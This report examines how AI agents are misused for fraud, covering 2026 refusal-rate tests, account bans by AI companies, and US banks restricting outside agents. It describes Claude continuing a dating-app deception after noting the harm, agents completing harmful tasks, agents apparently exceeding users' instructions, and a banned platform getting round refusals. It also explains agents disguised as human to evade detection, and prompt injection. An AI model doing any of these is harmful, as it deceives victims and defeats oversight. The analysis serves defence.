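Anthropic's newer models refuse harmful tasks more often. Anthropic (2026) gave its models control of a computer in a closed test environment and assigned them 112 harmful tasks, covering surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6%, compared with 58.9% for Haiku 4.5. The larger Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both refused 79.5%, and Mythos 5.1, a restricted-access model, refused 87.5%.

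The improvement from one Haiku to the next is good evidence because both models faced the same test. But Opus 5.5 still failed to refuse about one in five harmful tasks. Anthropic tested the models without the extra safeguards in its products, so a classifier might have stopped some of the tasks the models didn't refuse. The results, published on 2 October, don't include Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

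Earlier in the year, Anthropic had found the same weakness as CUAHarm. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the company's standard training was "likely less effective" when a model works through a screen. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes the passage and reports that tests on the previous Opus gave similar results.

A test at Fudan University in Shanghai shows how much companies differ. For *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents on a real phone with commercial Chinese apps. They based the tasks on violations that Chinese authorities and news media had reported. A person checked every action and blocked the final harmful ones, such as posting an abusive comment.

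On 50 of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 76% and completed 6%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 14% and completed 86%, while ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro refused 20% and completed 78%, so a fraudster could choose a model that completes most of these tasks.

Fraud was among the easiest kinds of misuse. In a larger set of 1,381 instructions, which tested only the model's first response, Gemini refused 7.2% of the harassment tasks but 1.4% of the fraud tasks. Sun and colleagues point out that many frauds consist of ordinary steps such as sending a message or posting contact details, whereas an insult is visible in the instruction. But GPT-5.4 refused 41.7% of the same fraud tasks, so this can't be the whole explanation, and a company can evidently get its model to recognise fraud more often.

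The overall refusal rates need some care to interpret because the researchers define misuse by Chinese regulations, and their tasks include posts that argue against marriage or show off wealth. A model that writes such a post hasn't necessarily failed. This objection doesn't apply to the fraud tasks.

*OSGuard*, another test from June 2026, measures whether an agent follows harmless instructions safely. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) set up computers so that a careless shortcut would cause damage, for instance by overwriting an unrelated file. The agent completed 37.8% of the 45 tasks unsafely. Because the instructions were harmless, the results don't show whether an agent would refuse a fraudster.

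The researchers added a classifier as a guardrail. This second model reviewed each action before the agent took it. The best one judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly in a separate test, but when it supervised whole tasks, unsafe completions fell only from 17 tasks to 15 (37.8% to 33.3%). Judging actions one at a time is evidently a poor way to predict how a whole task will end.

### The accounts that companies have banned

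OpenAI and Anthropic have both banned fraudsters, but the cases they describe in most detail involve written messages and software, not an agent clicking through a screen. Fraudsters may not need screen agents yet, or the companies may not have noticed fraudsters using them. The companies publish only a selection of their cases, so readers can't tell from those cases which explanation is right.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scam scripts, translation and impersonation. In February 2026, OpenAI reported banning another Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency to trap young men in Indonesia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the network's members typed some requests to ChatGPT by hand and also used an automated chatbot. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers*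 (2026) reports that other banned accounts posed as law firms and US officials.

Anthropic's largest fraud case also involved dating. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps and claimed that users would meet only real people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 invented personalities run by Claude, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Users had to buy more messages once they used up their allowance. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI personalities, to make video calls and reassure suspicious users.

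Claude almost never broke character in the conversations that Anthropic sampled. Anthropic had access to about 2.36 million messages, but the messages alone gave Claude little reason to refuse. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed that the users were paying because they believed they were talking to a person. In a few cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on.

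The accounts were more revealing. Most were connected to reseller networks, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. Microsoft uses similar evidence for Quick Assist. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including its employees' accounts, and notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used to edit photos and suggest replies.

Fraudsters are harder to detect when they use several companies' models, because each company sees only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some users switch between AI models at different stages of their work. AI companies would therefore benefit from sharing information about banned users, as AnyDesk planned to do with other remote access companies.

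A ban may not keep a user out for long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave biologists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The platform also sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Its customers were scientists, but a scam network could also return under new identities and use another model for refused requests. A ban still delays such a network, adds to its expenses, and gives the company more evidence for recognising the next account.

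### What monitoring costs in privacy

The people on the fake dating apps had never agreed to let Anthropic read their messages and didn't know that Claude was writing to them. Some of the conversations Anthropic sampled included users' accounts of serious illness or distress. The company had a good reason to investigate, and the victims would probably have wanted the scam to end, but finding it required reading messages they had written to someone they hoped to date.

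Agents that use a screen expose even more to the AI company. A screenshot of an inbox may show messages from a dozen people who have no account with the company. Unless the model runs on the user's device, the company has to receive the screenshot, but it can decide how long to keep it and who may look at it.

Some business customers arrange for "zero data retention", under which the AI company doesn't store their requests. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want this. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't search past requests for a pattern. The platform for biologists used such a service to hide what its customers were doing. Anthropic now argues that companies can offer advanced biology capabilities safely only if they retain some data and verify who the users are.

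That may be reasonable for research on dangerous viruses, but it would be a lot to ask of someone who wants an agent to order groceries. A company could keep only the sessions that a classifier flags and quickly delete the rest. This would protect most users' privacy, but it could easily miss a case like the dating apps, where each conversation looked normal and the fraud became visible only across many accounts. It seems a better compromise to check account and payment details first and read content only when those look suspicious, though this would still miss a fraudster with an ordinary subscription and a valid card.

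### Agents on the user's own machine

OpenClaw is an agent program that people can run on their own computers with a model of their choice. If the model belongs to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the program sends its requests to that company, which can refuse them or ban the account. The company does not control the rest of the agent, so the user can remove approval prompts or delete logs. If the user runs an open-weight model on the same computer, nothing needs to reach an AI company.

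| Safeguard | The company's own agent | OpenClaw with a company's hosted model | OpenClaw with an open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The company trains them | The company trains them | The developer may train them, but the user can alter the model |
| Classifiers | The company can check every request and screenshot | The company can check whatever the program sends | Only if the user installs them |
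| Rate limits and bans | The company sets them | The company sets them | None, apart from the speed of the user's hardware |
| Approval prompts and logs | The company designs them | The user can change them | The user can change them |

The model an agent runs on matters more than the name of the program. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, Claude Code and a third agent, mostly with open-weight models, on tasks that reached a harmful goal through steps that each looked legitimate. When Claude Code ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 73.63% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic wrote Claude Code, but this result doesn't reflect Claude's training because the agent was running on Alibaba's model.

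Open-weight models also completed most of the harmful tasks in the Fudan test. AutoGLM-Phone completed 48 of the 50 and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B completed 39. Neither refused any. GUI-Owl is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and it took an average of 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 seconds for a person. Gemini took more than five minutes and cost about 21 cents per task. The small model would therefore suit a fraudster who wants to send thousands of messages, though they would still need phones and accounts to send them from.

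When Sun and colleagues asked GUI-Owl to judge harmful instructions instead of carrying them out, it labelled 68.8% of them as harmful. They found that the parts of the model associated with safety were much less active when it received the same instructions as tasks. Strengthening that activity restored many of the refusals, with little effect on the model's speed.

A developer could build this into a model before releasing it, which would help against people who use the model without modifying it. A more determined fraudster controls the whole system, so he can undo the change or keep an older copy, much as ScreenConnect customers with their own servers kept an old version. The logging in Microsoft's interface for Fara-1.5 has a similar limit. Awadallah and colleagues say that the interface records every action so that users can review it. This helps an honest user whose agent makes a mistake,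 but not when the user is the fraudster, because he is the one who reviews the log.

Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to help build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so the ban stopped his work with Claude but not the surveillance. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises open-weight models run locally.

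Local models benefit users who mean no harm, because screenshots of their bank accounts and private messages can stay on their own devices. It would be hard to keep that privacy while giving a company enough access to catch the few who abuse the models. Without that access, the services the agent uses, such as the messaging app or the bank, have to detect misuse themselves. Sun and colleagues say this is especially difficult on phones, because an agent that taps the screen doesn't produce the technical signals that websites use to recognise an automated browser.

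## US banks and the AI agents found in customer accounts

When an AI company can't recognise a harmful payment, the bank may have the last chance to stop it. In October 2026, it emerged that large American banks had been finding agents they had never approved inside customers' accounts. Several banks blocked outside agents, and by late November some had also changed their terms to make customers responsible for whatever an agent does.

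### What Axios reported

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* on 22 October that major banks were detecting outside agents at work in customer accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password. Most banks' rules forbid this by requiring people to log in to their own accounts. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said the banks hadn't had a chance to vet these agents.

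Some banks had also tracked agents that phoned call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. One executive said banks struggled to tell whether a user had authorised an agent or the agent had "gone rogue" and got into the account by itself.

The article's sources are anonymous, and it doesn't give the number of agents, report any losses or describe any incident in detail. The claim that agents acted independently is especially hard to assess, because the bank doesn't see what the customer told the agent. A $2,000 transfer into savings may be a mistake or what the customer asked for. A complaint from the customer could show which it was, but the article mentions none.

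A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but people familiar with the decision said it had begun to block outside agents. Both accounts can be true, because an agent that logs in at a customer's request breaks the bank's rules without being rogue. The bank may also have blocked agents before they got in.

### Who blocks or restricts agents

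The restrictions began about a week before the Axios article (Beliūnas, 2026, *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*). Meta had launched Muse, a personal assistant, in September. In mid-October, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citi and the broker Charles Schwab all said that outside agents could not move customers' money (PYMNTS, 2026, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes the three banks' policies.

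In November, Citi changed its online terms. A customer who gives an outside agent access to an account is now responsible for everything the agent does, even after a hack, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. The article also lists four other banks that had revised their terms and says Wells Fargo's changes would take effect on 24 November.

| Company | What it has done about outside agents |
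|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Will not let them operate in its systems until its own protective tools are ready; has revised its terms |
| Citi | Does not let them log in or make transactions; holds the customer responsible for their actions |
| Bank of America | Limits their access to deposits while it works out who is liable; has revised its terms |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking them, according to Axios's sources |
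| Charles Schwab | Does not let them move money; blocks Muse dozens of times a week |
| Wells Fargo | New terms from 24 November |
| PNC and Citizens | Have revised their terms |

Schwab's figure is the only public count, and it is small for a broker with tens of millions of accounts. Like Microsoft's count of blocked Quick Assist connections, it leaves out cases the company missed, but it suggests that Schwab can recognise Muse at least some of the time.

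### What a bank can observe

Suppose a woman in Ohio asks an agent to pay her electricity bill, and the agent runs in a browser on its maker's servers. The bank sees a login from an unfamiliar browser, without the cookie from her earlier logins, at an internet address belonging to a data centre in another state. If hundreds of other customers log in from the same group of addresses that week, the bank can be fairly confident that the addresses belong to an agent service, and it can block them all.

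The bank can also study how the user behaves. People type with uneven gaps between keystrokes, and their pointers curve and overshoot, while a program may enter an account number all at once and click the exact centre of every button. The pace of the session can be another clue, since an agent might fill in a form in under a second, then do nothing for five seconds while its model processes the next screenshot.

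If the agent runs on the customer's own laptop, most of these clues disappear. The device, cookie and location are hers, as they are when a fraudster works through Quick Assist. She may also have logged in herself before handing over to the agent. The bank can then look only at typing, pointer movements and timing, and a developer can make an agent imitate human habits by adding small delays and curved pointer movements.

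Honest customers' behaviour can also look automated. A password manager fills in a login instantly, and someone who controls a computer by voice may produce pointer movements that look like a program's. A bank that sees such signs would therefore do better to check the payment, especially when the payee is new, than to block the session.

Even perfect detection would show the bank only that software was operating the account, not who had instructed the software or what they had told it to do. Speakers at a November conference held by The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed the same problem in shopping. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

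### Read-only access

Read-only access lets software see account information but not move money or change settings. Most large US banks allow it or are moving towards it, according to Mills, and budgeting programs such as Quicken have used it for years. Citi still permits it through certain open banking providers, which pass account data to other firms with the customer's permission.

Typically, the customer signs in on the bank's own page and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues a digital token, which the software sends each time it reads the balance, so the software never receives the password. The bank can refuse any payment request, whatever led the agent to make it, and can cancel the token without locking the customer out.

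A limit enforced by the bank gives strong protection against an agent that makes mistakes or obeys an injected instruction, because the model can't override it. It protects privacy less well. A list of transactions can reveal a customer's doctor, rent and political donations, and a hijacked agent could send that list to a fraudster, who could use the details to sound convincing on the phone.

Read-only access also leaves the tedious work to the customer. An agent can alert her that $8,000 has been idle since March, but she has to move it herself. People who want an agent because they find banking websites hard to use would gain little. Some would probably go back to sharing their passwords, and the bank would again be unable to identify who or what was operating the account.

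### Agents that identify themselves

If agents identified themselves, a bank could set separate limits and checks for them. A payment company could do the same if agents used its own interface. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) suggests that digital identities could solve many of the problems with rogue agents.

One way to do this is for the AI company to attach a digital signature to each request its agent sends. The company keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one, which the bank uses to check the signature. A thief can't forge the signature without the secret key.

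The signature would prove which company's agent sent the request, but not that the customer had asked for the payment. To confirm that, the bank also needs a record of her permission, such as "pay the electricity company up to $150 a month until June". She would have to give that permission to the bank directly, because an agent relaying her instructions may have misunderstood them.

Identification works best for agents that run in a company's cloud, where the company controls the signing key. A program on the user's computer is harder to identify reliably, because whoever controls the computer may be able to copy the key or alter the program. A fraudster can also leave out the signature and pretend to be the customer. Banks would still need to look for unidentified agents, but fewer of those agents would be legitimate ones they had to sort out.

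Companies will identify their agents only if they gain something by it. If banks block every agent that identifies itself, as ICBC and others did with the Doubao phone, developers have a reason to make their agents look human. According to Beliūnas, some of the American banks that block agents are also helping Meta design an official means of access. Meta would then have a reason to make Muse use it.

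### Payment limits and a second device

In November, experts interviewed for *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (Barrett and Olinger, 2026) called for limits and oversight on agents that move money. A limit is easy to enforce once the bank knows it is dealing with an agent. With a cap of $200 a day, an agent that went wrong on Monday could lose at most $1,000 by the end of Friday. The bank could reduce the possible loss further by letting the agent pay only companies the customer has paid before.

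A low limit will also stop the agent from paying the rent. For larger amounts and new payees, the bank could ask the customer to approve the payment in its app on her phone while the agent works on her laptop. The bank, not the agent, would then supply the payee and amount she sees on her phone. This fits Bank of America's view that a person should approve money leaving an account. Customers may not mind much, since PYMNTS found that consumers want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase.

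This works only if the agent can't reach the second device. A code sent by text message offers little protection if the customer's messages also appear on the laptop.

A deceived user can defeat this safeguard, like any other prompt, by approving the payment, but the bank still gets a chance to delay the transfer or warn her about the payee. Limits on agents also help, because they work even if she trusts the caller completely. But the caller can ask her to make the payment herself, so the bank still needs its ordinary fraud checks.

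### Approval for one route only

A bank that requires approval on its website also has to protect its other channels, because an agent might try the mobile app, an API or the telephone. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) proposes a way to stop an agent from getting around a refusal by switching channels, or from using one channel's approval on another.

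Their protocol is for computer systems in general. If a bank used it for an agent that pays a customer's dentist $120, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The bank lists every route by which a payment can reach its ledger and makes sure that all of them pass through a checkpoint. To test this, it removes the checkpoint from its map of the system. If a route still reaches the ledger, the agent has a way round.
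2. When the agent requests the payment, software turns the request into a record with ten fields, including who is asking, the recipient, the quantity and the purpose. The same payment produces the same record on every route.
3. The checkpoint compares the record with what the customer has allowed and issues a ticket. The ticket names the route and also fixes the current state of the account and the agent's earlier actions.
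4. Just before the money moves, the checkpoint converts the request again and compares it with the ticket. It refuses if anything has changed. If everything matches, the ticket is used up and the ledger returns a receipt.

If the agent gets a ticket for the website and then presents it to the software interface, the checkpoint cancels the ticket and the agent has to apply for a new one. This applies even when the payment is identical, because the two routes can have different default settings. The website might send $120 once, while the software interface repeats the payment monthly by default.

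The protocol also keeps a lost receipt from leading to a second payment. The bank gives every attempt at the same job the same identifying code and accepts that code only once, so the agent can't assume the payment failed and send another $120. It reports the result as "indeterminate" until someone checks.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 12 kinds of action, such as deleting a document, sending a message or recording a ledger entry. Each was available through five interfaces, which made 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the software, and all 3,464 runs ended as they should have. The more informative test compared the full protocol with simpler ones:

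| Safeguards in use | Scenarios judged correctly, out of 1,732 |
|---|---|
| A check on one interface | 576 (33.3%) |
| The same rules on every interface | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| The full protocol | 1,732 (100%) |

The system missed 292 cases when it applied the same rules on every interface but used no tickets. In 96 of them the agent switched routes after approval, and in another 96 something changed between approval and action. In the remaining 100, the agent combined permitted steps to produce a forbidden result, for example by reading a confidential document through one interface and sending it to an outsider through another.

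The perfect score is weak evidence of how the protocol would perform against a real attacker, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the rules, no AI model took part, and the requests arrived in a tidy format that a bank might not receive. The comparison does show which failures the tickets catch, and why copying a bank's rules from its website to its app isn't enough.

The protocol depends on the bank having a complete list of routes. Axios's report of agents phoning call centres suggests that a bank could easily overlook one. A clerk who makes a transfer for a caller would have to send the request through the same checkpoint that the website uses.

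Zhu and Wang's protocol also works only if the bank knows who is acting. An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer, so the bank would first have to give agents their own identities. Even then, the protocol can only enforce what the customer has authorised. It doesn't assess the customer's intentions, so a deceived customer could still authorise a payment to a thief.

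### Fraud, deposits and choice

Banks have good reason to be cautious because they didn't choose or test the agent and may not be able to recover a transfer. JPMorgan warned that rogue agents could number in the thousands. Bank of America is working with agent developers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu.

But agents could also cost large American banks their cheap deposits, a worry Chinese banks share. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, and the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned in a report that agents could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, a customer would gain between $320 and $490 a year. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them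 $47 billion a year, close to half their combined profits.

The banks have raised this with regulators. The Apollo economist also argued that losing cheap deposits could affect the wider financial system, because banks use them to fund loans. That may be a reason for regulators to prepare, but it isn't a good reason for a bank to stop a customer moving her money to a better account.

The banks' own products add to the suspicion. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, a tool that moves customers' cash for them, and that Schwab is introducing a tool called Charley. A bank can supervise its own agent far more closely than Meta's, so treating them differently isn't necessarily unfair. But a bank's agent seems less likely than Meta's to recommend a competitor's savings account.

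Demand for outside agents already exists. In a PYMNTS survey, 37% of "AI power users" said AI was their main tool for managing their finances. These are the keenest users, so the figure for all customers is presumably much lower. Executives at several banks told Axios that customers will want agents and that the industry needs a middle ground.

Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that some smaller banks are letting agents in while JPMorgan and others restrict them, so customers who want an agent now can change banks. If the smaller banks publish their losses, they could provide the evidence that both sides lack. Letting agents in could also attract fraudsters, who will look for the bank with the weakest checks.

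The American Banker opinion article *The AI prompt that could wipe out banks' net interest income* suggests that banks could either compete by finding customers better rates in their own apps or work with AI companies. The Spanish bank BBVA already has an app inside ChatGPT, where customers in Germany and Italy can look at its products. That is much more limited than letting an agent pay bills, but it gives the bank some control over what information the agent gets.

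A ban is easiest to defend as a temporary measure. JPMorgan and Bank of America both describe their restrictions as temporary, but neither appears to have set an end date or said what requirements an agent would have to meet to be allowed access. Without published conditions, customers and competitors can't tell whether a bank is keeping agents out because it is still working on safety or because it wants to protect its deposits.

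### Who bears the loss

If a customer gives an agent her password and the agent pays too much or pays the wrong person, she will probably bear the loss. Regulation E, the main federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers, limits what a customer can lose through an unauthorised transfer, often to $50 if she reports a theft promptly. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it her card, code or other means of access.

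The official commentary on Regulation E gives the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer agreed to. The customer is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Beliūnas argues that, under the regulation, sharing a password therefore shifts liability to the customer.

The fact that an agent isn't a person may not help the customer. If the law treats the agent as her tool, she made the payment herself. If it treats the AI company as the person who received her password, the company exceeded her instructions, as the co-worker did. Either way, she should tell the bank as soon as something goes wrong and change the password so the agent can't log in again.

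The customer is better protected if a criminal steals her password from the AI company. She didn't give it to him, so the transfer would ordinarily be unauthorised and the bank would bear most of the loss. Citi's new terms put even this loss on the customer. However, a contract can't waive consumers' rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E. Under the commentary, a customer's carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a bank card, also can't increase her liability. A court might therefore refuse to enforce this part of Citi's terms.

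| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the bill or exceeded its instructions | The customer | Whether she can recover anything from the AI company |
| A thief stole the password from the AI company | Mostly the bank | Whether the banks' new terms can change this |
| A hidden instruction made the agent pay a thief | Unclear | Whether the agent or the thief made the transfer |
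| A caller tricked the customer into giving him the password and made the transfer himself | Mostly the bank | Whether the answer changes if he uses her agent |

Prompt injection is the hardest of these cases to fit into Regulation E. The bank can argue that the customer gave the agent access and the agent made the payment, while the customer can argue that a thief took control of the agent and that she never gave the thief anything. The regulation distinguishes between people who received the password from the customer and people who stole it, but it doesn't account for an agent that has legitimate access and follows a stranger's instructions.

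Lawyers expect disputes over AI agents to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance in 2026, and state attorneys general have urged Congress to do the opposite, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. In December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly making customers bear losses caused by agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

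The banks have a fair point that they shouldn't have to cover losses caused by software they never approved. But customers can't easily judge whether an agent can resist a hidden instruction, and if they pay for every failure, banks and AI companies have little financial reason to prevent more. AI companies know the most about their agents' weaknesses, yet Google, for one, also tells users they are responsible for what its agent does. Bank of America and agent developers are now writing liability rules that could make the developers pay for some of their agents' mistakes.
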